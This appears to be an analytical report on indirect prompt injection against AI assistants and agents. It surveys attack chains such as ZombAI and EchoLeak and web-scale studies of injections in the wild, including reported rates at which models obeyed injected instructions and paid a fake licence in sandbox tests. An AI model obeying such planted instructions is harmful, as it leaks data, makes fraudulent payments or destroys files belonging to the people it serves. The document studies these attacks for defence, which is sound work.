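Only two of the thirty-six attacks gave the attacker continuing control through prompts alone. In October 2024, the ZombAI demonstration put instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check GitHub issues for new commands. In January 2026, Varonis's Reprompt attack made Copilot Personal keep fetching new prompts from the attacker's server until the session ended.

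Other attackers gained remote control by having an agent run ordinary malware, which then handled the communication. Control through prompts is probably so rare because an attacker who can run a program on the victim's machine has little reason to keep controlling the machine through a language model that may refuse.

The number of stages in an attack is a poor predictor of how much harm it does. CamoLeak has three stages and a CVSS score of 9.6, while the attack that made GitHub Copilot change its own settings has four stages and a score of 7.8. In the Freysa case of November 2024, somebody used a three-stage attack to persuade an AI agent to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. EchoLeak has four stages, but Microsoft said it had affected no customers.

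The number of stages in an attack mainly indicates how far it reaches. Persistence lets one message do damage many times, and spreading increases the number of victims, so both matter to a firm estimating total losses. But each extra step can fail, so an attacker who can get the password file in two steps has no reason to use five.

### Searching a billion pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe a large academic search for real-world injections. Their main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched about half of its October 2025 edition, 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Many matches were tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups and partly one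 at a time.

They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the most common one tells the model to return random numbers.

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 81% of the injections and users had placed under 2%, for example in comments. About 70% of the injections in the full collection were in places that a browser never displays, such as the headers a server sends with each page. Many were evidently aimed at the programs that collect pages for AI companies.

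| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Forbidding reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or job applicant | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

An injection can appear in more than one row. The thirteen attempts at theft were on ten pages, and nine of the attempts were only for the application's standing instructions. The disruptive group contains 157 injections with commands to do things such as delete files or database tables, which would be dangerous if an agent ran them. How much of the collection is malicious depends on whether one counts a site owner who feeds nonsense to an uninvited scraper.

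Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injections they had found. They gave 100 of them to 13 models in four formats, and asked each model only to summarise the page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. It was highest when the page arrived as plain text, probably because plain text does not show which words were invisible on the page. In six trials, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

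These rates don't directly measure theft or code execution, since the models had no tools and most of the injections asked for something silly. The low rates for the longer formats are also partly due to excessive text length, which caused errors in about a quarter of trials when the models received the complete response from the server.

### What the security teams found

Google described its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to assess whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and then checked the results by hand. The search found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts to promote businesses, and pages meant to waste a scraper's time. Attempts at data theft were few and crude. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

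The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive, whose monthly editions range from two to three billion pages.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that attackers had "actively weaponized" indirect injection. It cited twelve examples from the firm's monitoring of web traffic and gave percentages but no totals. About 29% of the injections only made a model produce irrelevant output, and 14% tried to destroy data. The team rated severity by what the attacker seemed to want, so a hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would follow it.

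Its most convincing case is a scam advertisement for military glasses. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, with labels in the code for the different methods. Somebody had put work into this and hoped to make money from it. Even so, the team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in use.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examines two campaigns from 2026. One site posed as the documentation for a programming library and told visiting agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to recommend it as the genuine site. Zscaler's research director told SC Media that the small sums may be deliberate, since they would fall below agents' spending limits and the thresholds for fraud alerts.

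Zscaler built an agent with payment tools and no spending limit, and tested 26 models in it. Four paid for the fake licence, in a sandbox with no real money. In the other test, no model accepted the false DeBank site as genuine when it also had the real one for comparison. Without the real site, one model accepted the false one in each of two set-ups. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received funds, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so those transfers are not evidence that an agent had obeyed the site.

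| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Was any agent seen to obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, plus two search engines | 15,387 injections, 13 for data theft | Only in tests, in 1.6% of summaries |
| Google | Several editions of Common Crawl | No totals; malicious class up 32% | No case reported |
| Palo Alto Networks | The firm's own web monitoring | 12 examples; percentages without totals | No confirmed case for the fake advertisement |
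| Zscaler | Two campaigns | Two groups of hostile sites | Only in tests, where 4 of 26 models paid |

The studies also overlap. A site selling running shoes appears in both Palo Alto Networks' list and Zscaler's, so adding up the vendors' cases would count some attackers twice.

Secondary accounts can misreport test results as real losses. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a news report with the same title as Zscaler's report, makes clear that the results came from Zscaler's own sandbox. But the OECD incident database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses", in a summary the database labels as AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from such entries will include thefts with no known victim.

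### Signs of organisation

Forcepoint, another security company, monitored live sites for a few stock phrases. The examples in its *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* include attempts at financial fraud and at stealing the keys that programs use to log in to services. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it interpreted as a sign of organised tooling.

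Shared wording is weak evidence that sites have the same operator. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one template that tells a model to repeat a fixed phrase forever appears on 1,018 hosts. People copy jokes and anti-scraping tricks from one another, and hosting software can insert the same header on every site it serves. Zscaler found one GitHub account with ten projects that led to similar hostile sites, which is better evidence because it connects the sites to one operator.

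Underhill (2026) reported on 13 August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This fits the signs of commercial effort in the two scams, but developing such tools does not show that criminals have stolen anything with them.

### Why there are so few confirmed attacks

Researchers have demonstrated dozens of chains, but the clearest case of an attacker using one against unwilling victims is the theft of Cline's publishing credentials. Freysa's loss is not another such case, because the attacker wrote to the agent directly.

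Easier methods probably account for much of the difference. Google's researchers write that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that indirect injection long seemed exotic and difficult, with little reward because compromised AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. An attacker who wants a firm's mail can send an employee a false login page, which works without a search, a filter and a model all behaving as he hopes. The fake library Zscaler described reflects the same reasoning. It also asked human programmers for money, so the scammer did not depend on agents to get paid. Attacking Cline offered an unusually high reward for the effort, since anyone could file an issue and success gave access to a widely used program.

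Another possibility is that attacks succeed and nobody notices. EchoLeak would have left the victim with a broken image, and ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers. The Palo Alto Networks team admits that defenders have limited visibility into which injections work. A firm whose stolen password is later used against it may well blame phishing. Unnoticed success is plausible for data theft, but much less so for deleted databases and unwanted payments, which victims tend to discover. People have been publishing injections designed to cause both, yet none of the four web studies identifies a victim, more likely because those injections seldom work than because nobody noticed.

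Vendors also fix many flaws before the details are public. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak and ReLeak on its own servers before researchers published them, so a criminal who later copied either chain would have found at least one step blocked. With ordinary software, attackers can keep using a published flaw against customers who are slow to install the update, but customers of a hosted assistant have no update to install. This may partly explain why Google did not find the 2025 prompts in wide use.

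But repairs cannot explain the whole gap. The model still follows instructions from strangers after them, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from. ReLeak's Bing route stayed open for at least twelve weeks after Cato reported it. Three parties independently found the flaw in GitHub Copilot's settings, so criminals could presumably have found it too. Cline's maintainers left a flaw open for more than five weeks after Khan first reported it, and an attacker got in during that time.

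Finally, attackers may not have caught up yet, but lack of time is a weaker explanation than lack of reward. Greshake and colleagues described the basic method in early 2023, so criminals have had more than three years to learn it. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes them easier to attack, and the reported criminal tools support that forecast. A hijacked assistant in 2023 could reveal a conversation, but an agent that holds publishing credentials or a means of payment offers attackers much more. The Cline incident and the two Zscaler campaigns are consistent with attackers having noticed this change.

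Low reward and early repair explain the public evidence better than a large number of hidden successes would. That evidence is strongest for the open web and weakest for email. All these searches began with known phrases, so they would have missed EchoLeak's message, which read like a note to a colleague. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and a hostile site can show its injection to AI visitors and an innocent page to everyone else. Nobody has published a comparable count for mailboxes, calendars or shared documents.

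### What gets published

The number of demonstrated chains is a poor guide to how easy they are to build, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. Suppose researchers make 20 attempts on commercial assistants, half succeed, and they publish those 10 chains. If the products then improve until only 1 attempt in 20 works, but automated tools let the researchers make 200 attempts, they will still publish 10, and a reader who sees only the publications would conclude that nothing had improved.

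The same selection can make attacks appear to get longer over time. A web page that made a chatbot leak its conversation was news in 2023. By 2026, a researcher who wanted a conference talk or press coverage needed something new, such as an attack that survives in memory or spreads to other users. A survey of "prominent" cases would then show more stages each year even if the typical attack had not changed. Three of the nine five-stage attacks in Brodt and colleagues' survey are partly Nassi's own work: Morris II, the hostile calendar invitations, and APwT, a 2024 demonstration in which the prompt had the model find out what the application could do. The survey's coding may still be right, but it would be more persuasive if a second team coded the cases independently.

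Aim Security, Radware, Noma, Zenity Labs, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler all sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they benefit if customers consider the danger serious. Their technical findings have mostly held up, since the affected vendors confirmed and repaired the flaws, but their wording deserves more caution. Zscaler describes its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact", while the academic search, which had far more data, found almost no attempts at theft. Google sells an assistant and benefits if customers consider the danger remote, but its account of what is on the web agrees closely with the academic one.

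Incident records undercount attacks because a firm that loses data through its assistant has good reasons not to announce it. Salesforce, for example, declined to say whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak. The public hears about demonstrations more readily than attacks, so the gap between them looks wider than it is. Vendors of hosted assistants are best placed to measure the gap. Microsoft's classifier already screens the mail that Copilot reads, so Microsoft could publish how many messages it blocks and how many of those try to take data, though this count would miss the messages that got through.
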